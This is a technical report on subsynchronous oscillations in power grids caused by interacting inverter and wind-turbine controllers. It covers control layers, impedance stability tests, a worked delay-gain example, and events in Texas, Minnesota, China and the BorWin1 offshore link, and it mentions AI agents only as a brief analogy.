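# Power grid oscillations caused by interacting controllers, and what they imply for AI agents

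## How inverters are controlled, and how stable controllers become unstable together

A power grid delivers alternating current, whose voltage rises and falls in a smooth wave 50 or 60 times a second (50 or 60 hertz, or Hz). For about a century, spinning generators in coal, gas, nuclear and hydroelectric stations produced nearly all of it. Solar panels and batteries produce direct current, so they need an inverter, a bank of fast electronic switches run by software that turns direct current into alternating current of the right frequency and size. Most modern wind turbines pass all or part of their output through such equipment, as do high-voltage direct-current links, which carry bulk power over long distances or under the sea. Engineers also call this equipment a "converter".

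Power grid oscillations are repeated swings in voltage, current or power on top of the normal AC waveform. Small oscillations are always present, but large ones disconnect power stations and damage equipment. *Real-World Subsynchronous Oscillation Events in Power Grids* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2022) lists nineteen events between 2007 and 2021 that involved wind or solar plants in North America, China, Australia and Great Britain. Many began when a transmission line went out of service, which changed the grid around the plant but not the plant itself.

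In *A Guide to Oscillations*, Miller (2024) describes what is new here as "less physics" and "more control". The mass of the rotor and the stiffness of its shaft largely determine how a machine in an older power station swings. An inverter's behaviour depends mostly on software, so the same hardware can behave well or badly depending on its settings. Engineers have measured these failures, reproduced many of them in simulation and fixed a good number. The failures are therefore firm evidence of how automatic controllers that work well alone can fail together, and a natural comparison for AI agents that adapt to one another.

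### The layers of control

The vast majority of commercial inverters are grid-following, according to the engineering guide *Diagnosis and Mitigation of Observed Oscillations in IBR-Dominant Power Systems* (Miller, 2024). An IBR, or inverter-based resource, is a plant that connects to the grid through inverters. A grid-following inverter measures the grid's voltage wave and injects current in step with it. A grid-forming inverter sets its own voltage wave, which helps hold the grid's voltage and frequency steady.

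The fastest layer in a grid-following inverter is current control, which compares the actual current with its target and adjusts the switches to correct any difference. Engineers describe the speed of a control loop by its bandwidth, roughly the fastest change it can follow. Miller puts the typical bandwidth of current control at 100 to 300 Hz, which means it settles within a few thousandths of a second.

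To inject current in step with the grid, the inverter also needs a running estimate of where the voltage wave is in its cycle. A phase-locked loop (PLL) provides this estimate by comparing it with the measured voltage and speeding it up or slowing it down until the two agree. PLL speeds vary a good deal between designs. *Impact of Communication Delay and Sampling on Small-Signal Stability* (Ghimire, Venkatasubramanian and Torresan, 2025) simulates a plant whose PLL settings work out to a speed of roughly 8 Hz on a strong grid.

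Other loops set the target for the current. *Data-driven Modeling of Grid-following Control in Grid-connected Converters* (2025) describes an outer loop that compares active and reactive power with their reference values and passes the result to the inner loop. Active power does useful work. Reactive power flows back and forth between the plant and the grid, and plants use it to raise or lower the voltage.

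The standard way to keep these layers from disturbing one another is to run them at very different speeds. In the tests in *PLL-Less Synchronization of Grid-Following Converters Using a Voltage-Driven Frenet Frame* (2026), the inner current loop runs at 1 kHz and the outer power loop at 100 Hz, following a design rule that limits the outer loop to at most a tenth of the inner loop's speed. Each slow loop can then operate as if the faster loop beneath it had already settled. Analysts rely on the same separation. *Consideration of Control-Loop Interaction in Transient Stability of Grid-Following Inverters* (2026) sets the actual current equal to its target when it studies the outer loops.

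The plant controller sits above all of this. It measures voltage and power where the whole solar or wind farm meets the grid and sends commands to every inverter on the site. It can be very slow. Miller describes a plant voltage control with a time constant of ten seconds. Its commands also arrive late and in steps. Ghimire and colleagues list five plants on the French network whose controllers issue a new command every 60 milliseconds to one second, and each command takes a further 9 to 750 milliseconds to reach the inverters. Delays seem to be shorter in newer plants. Miller passes on reports, without confirming them, of total delays around 450 milliseconds in plants built before 2015, 200 in those built before 2020 and 100 now.

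Delay matters because a feedback controller works by pushing against an error. If the push arrives half a cycle late, the error has changed sign and the push adds to it. A delay of 100 milliseconds is trivial for a swing that takes ten seconds, but it is half a cycle for a swing at 5 Hz.

### Weak grids, modes and damping

The weaker a grid is, the more the voltage at a plant's terminals moves when the plant changes the current or power it injects. Engineers usually measure grid strength by the short-circuit ratio, which is the power the grid could feed into a fault at the connection point divided by the plant's rated power. Cheng and colleagues describe three 10-megawatt solar farms on a rural Canadian feeder with a fault level of about 120 megavolt-amperes, which gives a combined ratio of 4. In units scaled to the plant's rating, the ratio is 1/Xg, where Xg is the grid's impedance (its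 opposition to changes in current), so an Xg of 0.5 means a ratio of 2.

A weak grid creates a feedback loop that is almost absent in a strong one. The inverter measures the voltage and adjusts its current accordingly, and the current changes the voltage it measures next. Fan (2023), in *Mechanism Analysis of Dynamic Phenomena in Power Grids*, notes that designers of these controls inherited the method from motor drives and assumed a strong grid. Fan calculates that at a short-circuit ratio of 1.15, pushing 10 percent more active current into the grid lowers the voltage by 20 percent. The PLL also works less well in a weak grid, because the wave it tracks depends partly on the inverter's own output. One study reviewed by Cheng and colleagues found that a converter could run at a ratio as low as 1.3 if its PLL had a low gain, meaning that it corrected its estimate gently.

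The ratio is still just a rough guide, because it describes the grid only at 50 or 60 Hz and changes whenever a line trips or a large generator shuts down.

A mode is a frequency at which a system tends to oscillate after a disturbance, together with the rate at which that oscillation dies away, called its damping. If the damping is negative, the oscillation grows until equipment reaches a limit or disconnects. Subsynchronous modes are those below the grid's own frequency. According to NESO, which operates Great Britain's electricity system, they always exist and usually produce only small, adequately damped oscillations.

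Changing only the delay in a system can greatly change its damping. Ghimire and colleagues studied a simple feedback loop with a mode near 0.9 Hz and a damping ratio of 11.5 percent (at zero, an oscillation never dies away). A delay of 0.1 seconds cut the ratio to 2.8 percent, and 0.2 seconds made it negative. At one second the loop was stable again, with a ratio of 5.3 percent, because the late correction arrived at a less harmful point in the cycle. A shorter delay is therefore usually safer, but not always, and testing at one delay proves little about the others.

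### Why one swing has several frequencies

Reports of the same event can give different frequencies, depending on whether the instrument recorded the voltage's magnitude or its waveform. Suppose the height of a 60 Hz voltage wave rises and falls 22 times a second. A chart of voltage magnitude shows a 22 Hz swing. But the waveform is mathematically equal to the original 60 Hz wave plus two smaller waves, at 60 − 22 = 38 Hz and 60 + 22 = 82 Hz. A frequency analysis of the waveform therefore shows components at 38, 60 and 82 Hz, and nothing at 22 Hz.

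Cheng and colleagues report this case from the network of Dominion Energy, a utility in the eastern United States. Recorders that stored 30 readings a second displayed the 22 Hz swing at 8 Hz, because at that rate a 22 Hz swing can produce the same readings as one at 30 − 22 = 8 Hz. *Analysis of Sub-synchronous Oscillations in West Murray Zone Power System in Australia* (2025), from the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO), gives an example from a 50 Hz grid, where a 73 Hz component of the waveform appears as a swing in magnitude at 73 − 50 = 23 Hz.

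Cheng and colleagues speculate that the relative size of the two mirrored components may also indicate the cause of an oscillation. One component dominated the current in the events where wind farms oscillated with capacitors on a transmission line, which they suggest points to the electrical network. In several other events the two components were similar in size, which they suggest points to control software.

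### The impedance test

Engineers predict whether a plant and a grid will be stable together by comparing their impedances, the ratio of voltage to current at each frequency. An inverter's impedance depends largely on its software, which determines how much the current changes when the voltage changes, whereas a cable's depends on its metal and geometry. Analysts can find an inverter's impedance without reading the code. They add a small ripple to a simulation at one frequency after another and record the response, as AEMO did for the solar farms in its study.

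Control software can give an inverter negative resistance, which wires and coils cannot have. Ordinary resistance drains energy from an oscillation, but an inverter that reacts late can add energy to it over some range of frequencies. Engineers call a device passive if it has no such range. According to Miller, the plant and the grid resonate at the frequency where their reactances, the parts of impedance that store and return energy, cancel. The oscillation dies away if the sum of their resistances at that frequency is positive and grows if it is negative.

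AEMO uses a more general form of the test, which rests on a single ratio:

L(s) = Zg(s) / Zi(s)

Zg is the impedance of the grid at the connection point, Zi is the impedance of the plant, and s is a form of frequency that engineers use to describe oscillations that grow or shrink. The ratio L = Zg/Zi describes one trip around the feedback loop. A small ripple in the current passes through the grid's impedance and becomes a ripple in voltage, which the plant turns back into current with the sign reversed. The returning ripple is −L times the original. If L equals −1 at some frequency, the ripple returns with the same size and phase, so it continues indefinitely with nothing driving it.

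At each frequency, L has a size and an angle, which define a point on a plane. As the frequency rises, the point traces a curve. If the curve passes close to −1, the system has a poorly damped mode. If it goes clockwise around −1, the combined system is unstable. In the simplest case, a ripple at some frequency returns in step with itself and larger than before. The frequency at which the curve passes around −1 is roughly the frequency of the oscillation. In practice, a ripple at one frequency also produces a ripple at the mirror-image frequency on the other side of 50 or 60 Hz, so analysts replace each impedance with a two-by-two table of impedances and apply a version of the rule that works for such tables.

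The test assumes that the grid is stable without the plant and that the plant is stable on an ideal grid, one with no impedance. Manufacturers can check the second assumption at the factory. The first is harder to guarantee when the grid contains dozens of other inverters, some of which may depend on the plant being studied for their own stability. For that situation, AEMO also runs the test in reverse, starting from a complete system known to be stable and examining what would happen if one plant were removed.

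### A worked example: one plant, two plants, three

In 2011 a Texas wind farm oscillated at 4 Hz after a line outage pushed its short-circuit ratio below 2. The grid operator found that slowing down the voltage control helped, although published theory held that faster voltage control makes a weak grid more stable. Cheng and colleagues reconciled the two by noticing that the theory concerned control inside the inverter, where delay is negligible, while the Texas wind farm controlled voltage at plant level, with a delay too long to ignore. This discrepancy led to a model simple enough to solve by hand.

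Their model has four parts. A voltage regulator keeps raising its command for reactive power as long as the voltage is too low, at a rate set by the gain Ki = 10. The command takes 0.1 seconds to reach the inverters. The inverters then approach the commanded value with a lag of 0.04 seconds. Finally, the grid turns reactive power into voltage in proportion to Xg = 0.5. One trip around the loop multiplies a disturbance by

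OL(s) = (Ki / s) × (1 − 0.05s) / (1 + 0.05s) × Xg / (1 + 0.04s)

where the middle fraction is a common approximation to the delay. The gain and the grid impedance appear only as a product, K = Ki × Xg, which is 5 for this plant. Setting OL(s) equal to −1 gives

0.002s³ + 0.09s² + (1 − 0.05K)s + K = 0

and the standard stability condition for a cubic is 0.09 × (1 − 0.05K) > 0.002K. The loop is therefore stable while K stays below about 13.8, and just above that value it oscillates at 2 Hz. (Cheng and colleagues read a slightly lower limit off a plot, 2.63 times the starting gain, or about 13.2. With the exact delay in place of the approximation the limit is 12.6.) A single plant, at 5, has a comfortable margin.

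The paper covers only one plant, and the extension to several is this report's own calculation. If several identical plants connect at the same point and regulate the same voltage, each measures the same error and makes the same correction. The grid responds to the sum of these corrections, so the gains add.

| Plants | Combined K | Frequency of the swing | Size of each swing relative to the last |
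| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5 | 1.1 Hz | 2 to 3% |
| 2 | 10 | 1.7 Hz | 40% |
| 3 | 15 | 2.0 Hz | 123% |

One plant alone settles almost at once, and two together settle after a few swings. With three, the oscillation doubles in size in less than two seconds. None of the plants is faulty, and all three run the same software with the same settings, so the cause is not a clash between different makers' products. Any plant tested on its own would pass, and so would any pair tested together.

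Without the delay, the loop would be stable at every value of K, however many plants joined. With a delay of 200 milliseconds, the limit on K drops to about 7.8, which one plant stays below but two exceed. At 450 milliseconds, the delay Miller reports secondhand for the oldest plants, the limit is about 3.9, and even a single plant oscillates. This explains Fan's conclusion that fast voltage control helps when it sits in the inverter but can cause trouble on a weak grid when it sits in the plant controller.

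The example is simpler than any real site. Three plants that each have a short-circuit ratio of 2 would share a ratio of 0.67, and no operator would connect them at full output. But only the product matters, so plants with a gain of 25 at a ratio of 5 give the same table. The model also leaves out active power, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that it therefore cannot explain why many real oscillations worsen when a plant exports more. It also does not reproduce the Texas frequency, which was 4 Hz in the field. The simple version gives 2 Hz, and a variant with a more elaborate regulator gives 4.6 Hz.

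Real plants that share a connection point also use droop, a rule that lowers a plant's voltage target slightly as its reactive output rises. Without droop, nothing would determine how the plants share reactive output, and one plant's output could drift up while another's drifted down. Droop prevents this but does little for stability here. A droop of 0.05, the value in the simulated plant of Ghimire and colleagues, would raise each K in the table by 0.5, which leaves two plants stable and three unstable.

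A laboratory test of a different arrangement shows a similar trade-off between gain and delay. In *Experimental Characterisation of Distributed Reactive Power Sharing under Communication-Induced Stress* (2026), parallel grid-forming inverters exchanged messages five times a second to share reactive power. All three gains tested worked with delays of up to 90 milliseconds. At 100 milliseconds, the system was stable but slow with the lowest gain, oscillated with the middle one, and had a lasting sharing error and a large voltage deviation with the highest.

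### Four different things called interaction

Engineers use the word "interaction" for several mechanisms that need different cures, and much confusion about these events comes from running them together.

In one kind of interaction, a plant's controller reacts with the network's lines, transformers and capacitors. The Texas wind farm is an example, as are the three Canadian solar farms, whose output oscillated in 2015 after a capacitor was switched in at the substation. Cheng and colleagues modelled the three farms as one source and found that the capacitor triggered the oscillation but did not contribute to the mode. The operator stopped the oscillation by closing a breaker that lowered the grid's impedance, with no second controller involved.

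Controllers can also interact with each other without a communication link, because each one changes the voltage that the others measure. AEMO found that some solar farms changed the effective grid impedance at their neighbours' connection points, at frequencies that the short-circuit ratio does not cover. The distinction between this case and the previous one depends partly on what counts as the grid, since Zg in the impedance test includes every other plant on it. Miller uses "interacting" more narrowly, only for plants that swing in opposite directions and exchange energy, and treats plants that swing in step as one group oscillating against the grid. By that definition, the three identical plants in the worked example do not interact with each other, although none of them would oscillate alone. Miller also warns that an oscillation may stop when a particular plant disconnects even if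 that plant is not the cause. In the example, disconnecting any one of the three plants would stop the oscillation.

A controller may instead interact with a rotating machine. The long shaft of a steam turbine and its generator can twist back and forth at its natural frequencies. In 1977, at Square Butte in North Dakota, an alternating-current line went out of service, and the current control of a direct-current link then reinforced an 11.5 Hz twisting motion in a nearby generator. A change to the link's controls stopped the oscillation. In western China in 2015, oscillations from wind farms matched the twisting frequencies of generators at a thermal power station, and protective relays shut those generators down.

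Finally, a forced oscillation need not involve any unstable loop. A single source, such as a sticking valve, a failed sensor or a badly set controller, pushes on the grid at a regular rhythm, and the grid oscillates for as long as the pushing lasts. The oscillation has a steady size, often has a square or sawtooth shape, and can travel a long way. The *January 11 Oscillation Event Report* from NERC, the body that oversees grid reliability in North America, traces an oscillation across the whole eastern grid of the United States to a disturbance at one plant, whose rhythm resonated with modes the grid already had. Miller's experience suggests that most oscillations start with a single misbehaving plant, though the guide calls the evidence anecdotal and places real events on a continuum between forced oscillations and poorly damped modes. The distinction still matters to operators, because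 they stop a forced oscillation by finding its source and shutting it off, but correct a poorly damped mode by changing the settings, the power flows or the network until it is damped again.

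## Wind farms in Texas and China, 2007 to 2017

On 8 October 2007, grid operators in south central Minnesota opened two circuit breakers during a routine switching procedure. This left a 100-megawatt (MW) wind farm and a group of gas turbines with only one path to the rest of the grid, a 345-kilovolt line containing series capacitors. Utilities put these devices in long lines so that the lines can carry more power. Within about 0.3 seconds, the current rose from less than 100 amperes to around 1,000, oscillating at 9.44 Hz. The current damaged nearby conductors and components in some of the wind turbines.

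Engineers had known since the early 1970s, when a generator shaft broke on two occasions at the Mohave power station in Nevada, that series capacitors can make a conventional generator's shaft twist back and forth. According to Cheng and colleagues, the Minnesota planners ran the standard screening for this problem on the gas turbines, found a low risk and installed no protective relays. They assumed that the wind turbines were not susceptible. Later analysis showed that the oscillation did not match any twisting frequency of the gas turbines, so the screening seems to have been right about those turbines.

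### Texas, 2009

A similar event in south Texas two years later did more damage. *Sub-Synchronous Grid Conditions* (Gross, 2010) gives the timing. Just after six in the morning on 22 October 2009, a fallen wire caused a fault on a 345-kilovolt line, and breakers disconnected the line about 0.05 seconds later, as they should. This left the wind farms connected to the grid only through the series capacitors at a station called Rio Hondo. About 0.2 seconds after the breakers opened, the voltage had passed 1.5 times its normal value and the turbines were probably already suffering damage. The voltage kept rising to nearly twice normal until the capacitors' bypass operated, a second and a half after the fault.

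Cheng and colleagues put the affected wind capacity at 680 MW and say that currents of 20 to 30 Hz appeared within 150 milliseconds. NERC's *Sub-Synchronous Interaction between Series-Compensated Transmission Lines and Generation* (2011) puts the capacity at 485 MW, from about 300 turbines on two farms. Both accounts say that the turbines' controls interacted with the capacitors on the line, and that the damage included the turbines' crowbar circuits, which short out the power supply during an overvoltage. Cheng and colleagues also report damage to the capacitors.

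Conventional relays were of little use because they filter out almost everything except 60 Hz. When Gross replayed the recording through an ordinary overcurrent relay, two of its three detection elements responded briefly and then reset, and the third did not respond at all. Several manufacturers said no relay on the market could detect the condition. Engineers therefore programmed a new detection method into an existing relay, which the utility installed in May 2010. On the 2009 recording, it tripped 170 milliseconds after the oscillation began, while Gross had aimed for about 100. Damage started at around 200 milliseconds, so the breakers had very little time to open.

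When the utility later rebuilt the line with heavier conductors, it permanently reduced the series capacitance, which weakened the resonance. The wind farms' owners confirmed that they had changed the turbines' software to add damping controllers, extra control loops that drain energy from an oscillation. The utility also retired the special relay.

### How the turbines feed the oscillation

A transmission line's inductance limits the power it can carry over a long distance. A series capacitor cancels part of that inductance, so the line behaves like a shorter one. Utilities describe the amount cancelled, called compensation, as a percentage of the line's reactance at 60 Hz. The Minnesota line had 60 percent compensation and the Texas line had 50 percent. The Texas wind farms connected partway along the line, so after the fault their current passed through all of the capacitors but only part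 of the line. This raised the effective compensation to 80 percent.

The reactance of an inductor falls as the frequency falls, while that of a capacitor rises. At some frequency below 60 Hz the two cancel, and only resistance then limits the current. This resonant frequency is

f = 60 × √k

where k is the capacitors' reactance divided by all the inductive reactance in the loop, both at 60 Hz. If k is 50 percent, the resonance is at 42 Hz, or about 0.70 times the grid frequency. The recorded frequencies were lower because the turbines and transformers add inductance of their own. The 24 Hz in the Texas recordings corresponds to a k of 16 percent.

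A current at this frequency would normally die away quickly, but the turbines in both events could add energy to it. They were type-3 turbines, also called doubly-fed induction generators. In these generators, the stator (the stationary winding) connects directly to the grid, and a converter feeds the rotor winding so that the rotor can turn at different speeds as the wind changes.

Cheng and colleagues take the case of a rotor turning at 0.75 times its nominal speed, with a resonance at 0.70 times the grid frequency. A current at the resonant frequency creates a magnetic field that rotates at 0.70 times the normal speed, so the rotor is turning slightly faster than this field. Slip is the difference between the two speeds as a share of the field's speed:

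slip = 1 − 0.75/0.70 = −0.07

A rotor resistance of r appears to the grid as r divided by the slip, which is about −14r here. The minus sign means the machine acts as a generator at the resonant frequency, and the current grows if 14r exceeds the positive resistance in the rest of the loop.

Light winds are more dangerous because the rotor turns more slowly, which brings its speed closer to the field's. At a rotor speed of 0.95, the rotor is much faster than the field, and the same formula gives an effective resistance of only −2.8r. Adding capacitors also increases the danger because it raises the resonant frequency and brings the field closer to the rotor's speed. For a rotor at nominal speed, raising compensation from 50 to 75 percent changes the effective resistance from −2.3r to −6.5r.

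Engineers call this the induction generator effect, and it could happen in an induction generator with no software. The rotor's converter strengthens the effect. Its current control opposes any departure of the rotor current from its target, so it acts like extra resistance in the rotor circuit. Dividing this resistance by a negative slip makes it extra negative resistance on the grid side. Cheng and colleagues cite simulations in which a higher gain in the rotor's current control made the oscillation worse.

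Cheng and colleagues treat the induction generator effect as the common mechanism and the control as something that aggravates it, whereas Gross attributes the Texas event to the turbines' control system and distinguishes it from the traditional effect. The worked example probably overstates the bare machine's contribution, because the example's resonance is at 42 Hz and all the recorded events were below 30 Hz. At the same rotor speed, the formula gives only −1.1r at 24 Hz and −0.3r at Minnesota's 9.44 Hz, and rotor windings have little resistance. Most of the negative resistance therefore probably came from the converter, which supports Gross, although the simple circuit leaves out a good deal.

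Software can supply positive resistance as well as negative. A damping controller does this at frequencies where its designers expect a resonance, while using little power at 60 Hz. Its weakness proved to be that it has to be tuned to conditions the designers foresaw.

### Texas, 2017

After 2009 the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid for most of the state, required new generation projects to study the risk of these oscillations. Several type-3 wind farms then connected along another 345-kilovolt line with series capacitors, between the Lobo and North Edinburg stations. Studies identified this risk at each farm, and the owners installed damping controls. In 2017 farms on this line oscillated with the capacitors three times in just over two months.

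O'Keefe, Rezaei and colleagues describe all three in *Simulation of 2017 Wind Farms into Series Capacitor Sub-Synchronous Oscillation Events* (2018). They worked for ERCOT and for American Electric Power (AEP), the utility whose network oscillated. On 24 August a section of the line tripped by mistake, leaving two farms connected through two banks of capacitors. An oscillation began immediately and continued until the capacitors' protection bypassed them. About twenty minutes later, with the line section still open, someone manually put the capacitors back into service. The oscillation returned at once and grew rapidly, and both farms tripped within a second.

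On 27 September a fault disconnected a section at the other end, and a different pair of farms oscillated with the same capacitors. The farms tripped within 24 cycles (0.4 seconds) of the fault. On 27 October a fault disconnected the section that had tripped in August, and the pair of farms from August oscillated again, but the oscillation died away and both farms stayed online. None of the events damaged the turbines or the capacitors.

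*South Texas SSR* (Huang and Gong, 2018), ERCOT's first detailed presentation on these events, reports that the August and September farms had turbines from different makers. Each group oscillated with the capacitors when its own end of the line opened, so a mismatch between manufacturers does not explain the events. Neighbouring farms may still have mattered, because engineers had designed the damping for each farm without including the others. O'Keefe and colleagues say it is unclear whether that omission contributed to the failure.

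The problem took some time to recognise. Control room operators saw the disturbances as simple relay trips. The instruments that utilities use to watch for slow swings take 30 to 60 readings a second, too few to capture these oscillations. The evidence came from relays that recorded at least 2,000 samples a second. AEP told ERCOT about the problem in October, after the first two events, and in November ERCOT confirmed that the damping controls had been in service.

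To reproduce the events in simulation, O'Keefe and colleagues then built an electromagnetic transient (EMT) model, which calculates the waveform and the fast controls in detail, and added the manufacturers' models of six wind farms. Engineers could run the manufacturers' models but not see their control code. The simulations were wrong in both directions.

| Event | Recorded on the grid | Simulated |
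| --- | --- | --- |
| 24 August, line section trips | 27.7 Hz, continues until capacitors bypass | 29.1 Hz, slowly dies away |
| 24 August, capacitors return | 25.6 Hz, both farms trip | 29.5 Hz, both farms trip |
| 27 September | 22.5 Hz, both farms trip | 21.2 Hz, controls suppress it, no trip |
| 27 October | 26.5 Hz, dies away, no trip | 28.1 Hz, both farms trip |

The September error is the most worrying, because a planner who relied on that simulation would have wrongly concluded that the damping worked. The October error would have led to the opposite mistake. Small errors in frequency matter less than an error in the sign of the damping. O'Keefe and colleagues found that the results were highly sensitive to how much active and reactive power each farm was producing beforehand, and they had difficulty matching the manufacturers' models to the exact conditions before each event. The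 grid itself showed a similar sensitivity. In August and October the same farms were connected to the same capacitors with the same line section open, but the oscillation persisted only in August.

Cheng and colleagues partly attribute the failure of the original studies to inaccurate models, and say it took a year to reproduce the problem and design an acceptable fix. One manufacturer changed its controllers in the field in March 2018, and the other expected to do so in June. Huang and Gong warn that a fix of this kind may require a new controller design, not just different settings.

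A team at the University of South Florida had more success with less information, reproducing the events from public data alone, according to Cheng and colleagues. *Replicating Real-World Wind Farm SSR Events* (2020) attributes all three events to type-3 wind farms connected radially, meaning that the capacitors were on their only path to the grid. Reproducing a known result is easier than predicting it, but the team's success suggests that the basic mechanism could be understood without the manufacturers' code. The hard part was knowing whether a particular controller would provide enough damping on a particular day.

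### ERCOT's rules and their limits

ERCOT's *PRS Report* (2017) recommended the main ERCOT rule on these oscillations in April 2017, four months before the first of that year's events, so the rule was not a response to them. A committee had first considered the proposal in 2013, but disputes over who should pay, among other things, delayed it.

Under the rule, engineers first check from the network's layout whether fewer than fourteen simultaneous line outages could leave a generator connected radially through a series capacitor. If so, they apply the impedance test described earlier, looking for a resonance at which the total resistance is negative. They then run a detailed simulation to see whether the oscillation would die away and whether it would disconnect any equipment.

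The response depends on how many outages it would take to create the danger. If four or fewer are enough, a new generator needs an approved means of suppressing the oscillation before it connects. If it takes five or six, ERCOT can monitor the lines instead. When two more outages would create the danger, ERCOT must act, for example by returning a line to service within eight hours or by bypassing the capacitors. When one more would be enough, it has the capacitors bypassed promptly. The rule also requires protective relays on every series capacitor and a yearly review of the whole system.

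From the 2017 events, Huang and Gong concluded that studies near series capacitors must include detailed models of neighbouring plants, even plants with damping controls. Earlier studies had lacked this requirement. It is difficult to meet because, as Huang (2019) explains in *South Texas SSO Update*, a manufacturer cannot receive an area model that includes other manufacturers' turbines. The people who can change a controller's code may therefore be unable to see the full system in which it will operate.

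By then the Lobo–North Edinburg line had 1,338 MW of wind, developers had committed to another 703 MW, and more was under study. New simulations included all the improvements from 2017 and 2018, but again showed oscillations after some severe faults when the farms were producing relatively little power. Huang suggested that control tuning may have reached its "practical limit", and worried about having to retune old and new plants repeatedly, with several owners and manufacturers involved each time.

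Monitoring also became harder to sustain. *Sub-Synchronous Resonance Outage Monitoring Proposal* (Rose, 2020) reports that the number of generators ERCOT had to watch nearly doubled in one year. ERCOT had intended monitoring for a few older plants, but developers of new plants were using it to avoid paying for damping equipment. Each additional plant made operators more likely to have to bypass the capacitors, which reduces the power the line can carry and can force wind farms to cut their output. Rose proposed requiring new projects to suppress oscillations in the five- and six-outage cases too.

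Wind farms in south Texas oscillated again on 10 March 2023. Cheng (2024), in *Managing System Oscillations in the ERCOT System*, describes a line fault that left five farms with a combined capacity of 1,140 MW connected through two series capacitors. The farms oscillated at about 30 Hz until the capacitors were automatically bypassed, 1.2 to 1.3 seconds after breakers cleared the fault. Three of the farms were type-3 and two were type-4, in which all the output passes through a converter. *Sub-Synchronous Oscillation System Events* (2025), a briefing from ISON, a group of grid operators, reports a maximum power swing of 1,275 MW.

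Cheng advises against connecting inverter-based plants directly to series capacitors, and against layouts in which a likely outage would leave them connected that way. This implies that software cannot be relied on to solve the whole problem. According to ISON, ERCOT conducts 30 to 60 studies a year, and each still takes months or years to resolve because so many inverter models are black boxes. Manufacturers' models still cannot reproduce several of the observed events, often because nobody has validated them at these frequencies. Dissanayaka (2024), in *SSO Screening and Detailed Studies*, adds that any new generator or network change near series capacitors requires a new study.

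The concern now extends to equipment that uses power. ERCOT's *TAC Report* (2025) recommended specific requirements on subsynchronous oscillations for sites that draw 75 MW or more. Its revised definition of a control interaction includes the controls of these large loads along with those of generators and batteries.

### North China, 2012 to 2013

Cheng and colleagues report 58 oscillation events between December 2012 and December 2013 on a network in north China that carries wind power through Guyuan station to distant cities. The oscillations had frequencies of 6 to 9 Hz, and type-3 wind farms were again interacting with series capacitors. In a typical event, the oscillation grew and then levelled off.

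These events happened when the wind network was operating normally and all four sets of capacitors on the 500-kilovolt lines were in service. They did not need a fault or an unusual outage to start, and taking any one set of capacitors out of service stopped the oscillation. The events became much more frequent after many new wind farms connected in late 2012. Engineers later added damping loops to four turbines and installed a separate converter at Guyuan that injects currents to damp the oscillation. A separate converter is useful where owners cannot easily modify turbines already running.

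### Xinjiang, 2015

On 1 July 2015, a different kind of oscillation began at wind farms in Xinjiang, in western China. These farms used type-4 turbines, in which a converter separates the generator from the grid, so the slip mechanism does not apply, and series capacitors were not the cause. *Subsynchronous Interaction Between Direct-Drive PMSG Based Wind Farms and Weak AC Networks* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2017) describes it as a previously unreported type of interaction.

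The farms sent their power over long lines (109 and 134 kilometres, according to Cheng and colleagues) to a substation that fed the main 750-kilovolt grid. The grid was weak because so much wind capacity sat at the end of such long lines. At subsynchronous frequencies, the turbines' controllers can behave like a capacitor with negative resistance. They then form a resonant loop with the inductance of the lines, much like the loop in Texas but with software in place of the capacitor bank.

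The power swings of about 30 Hz spread through the grid and matched a twisting frequency of the turbine shafts at a thermal power station. Protective relays tripped generating units there, and power on a high-voltage direct-current link to central China fell from 4,500 to 3,000 MW. The thermal units did not cause the oscillation, although their shafts responded strongly to it.

The thermal station's capacity and distance are uncertain. In their list of events, Cheng and colleagues describe it as a 600-MW plant 48 kilometres away, but in their fuller account they give the station four units of 660 MW each. The lengths of the two long lines do not establish the distance to the station, because those lines connect the wind farms to their substation. Cheng and colleagues also do not say how many units tripped.

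The cause is also less certain than in Texas. Most oscillations on weak grids need high output, but the Xinjiang oscillation appeared even when a farm was exporting just 5 MW. Researchers suspected a badly implemented phase-locked loop. Later simulations cited by Cheng and colleagues confirmed that poor phase-locked loop settings can produce oscillations at these higher frequencies, and that the resulting mode can interact with a thermal generator's shaft. The simulations show that this explanation is possible, but they do not establish that the Xinjiang turbines had this fault.

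## BorWin1, and making converters from different makers work together

The wind farms in Xinjiang were far from the main grid, but they still shared it with large spinning generators. BARD Offshore 1, a wind farm about 100 kilometres out in the German North Sea, has no such generators on its network. A direct-current link called BorWin1 carries its power to the mainland, and the network on the seaward side of the link is small, with only cables, transformers and turbines.

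ABB installed the 400-megawatt link in 2009 for the grid operator TenneT, according to ABB's *DolWin2*, a leaflet about a later project. The farm has 80 Bard 5.0 turbines and officially opened on 26 August 2013, according to Power Technology's *BARD Offshore I Wind Farm, North Sea*. The link and the turbines therefore came from different companies. The turbine maker may not have written the turbines' control code, since it may have bought the converters from another company.

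A converter on an offshore platform turns the wind farm's alternating current into direct current. It also has to create the 50 Hz voltage wave that the turbines follow, because nothing else offshore can. Power electronics handle virtually all the power in such a network (Beloqui Larumbe, 2024, *Harmonic Stability and Distortion in Offshore Wind Farms*). Designers also keep the network's resistance low to avoid wasting energy, which leaves little to damp an oscillation.

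### Two years of trouble

The problems began in 2013, as the turbines fed in more power. Buchhagen, Rauscher and colleagues (2015) report in *BorWin1* that converters can resonate with the natural frequencies of such a grid and cause high-frequency oscillations. They worked for TenneT and concluded that the usual planning studies were not sufficient. The impedance of an offshore cable network varies with frequency very differently from that of a grid on land.

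The link shut down unexpectedly several times, most recently in February 2014. In March, an electrical component on the converter platform caught fire and smouldered. offshoreWIND.biz's *TenneT Working to Power Up BorWin 1* (2014) reports that crews had finished the cleaning and repairs by late June, but TenneT wanted more tests before power could flow again. A restart planned for June did not happen, according to offshoreWIND.biz's *Bard Offshore 1 Wind Farm Remains Out of Operation* (2014).

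Beloqui Larumbe describes the technical side of what was probably the same episode. When the farm raised its output to full capacity in 2014, it began to interact with the offshore converter station. The resulting oscillations damaged the station's filters, which absorb unwanted frequencies, and shut the farm down for several months. Beloqui Larumbe puts the lost revenue at hundreds of millions of euros.

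TenneT worked with ABB and the wind farm's operator to find the cause, and engineers took measurements on the turbines, the substation and the converter platform. TenneT explained publicly in June 2014 that wind power entering the link has to meet certain technical standards, and can otherwise overload equipment and trigger a shutdown. This seems to place the fault with the wind farm, although the tests to identify the cause were still under way.

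They were still under way the following January. *In the media* (Thalman, 2015) summarises a report in the newspaper *Die Welt* that only some of the 80 turbines were connected and that the problems were costing as much as 2 million euros a day. The farm would produce 9,600 megawatt-hours a day at full output, so that figure is equivalent to about 208 euros per megawatt-hour and probably describes the worst days rather than the average. The same report attributes damage in March 2014 to heavy seas and does not mention a fire.

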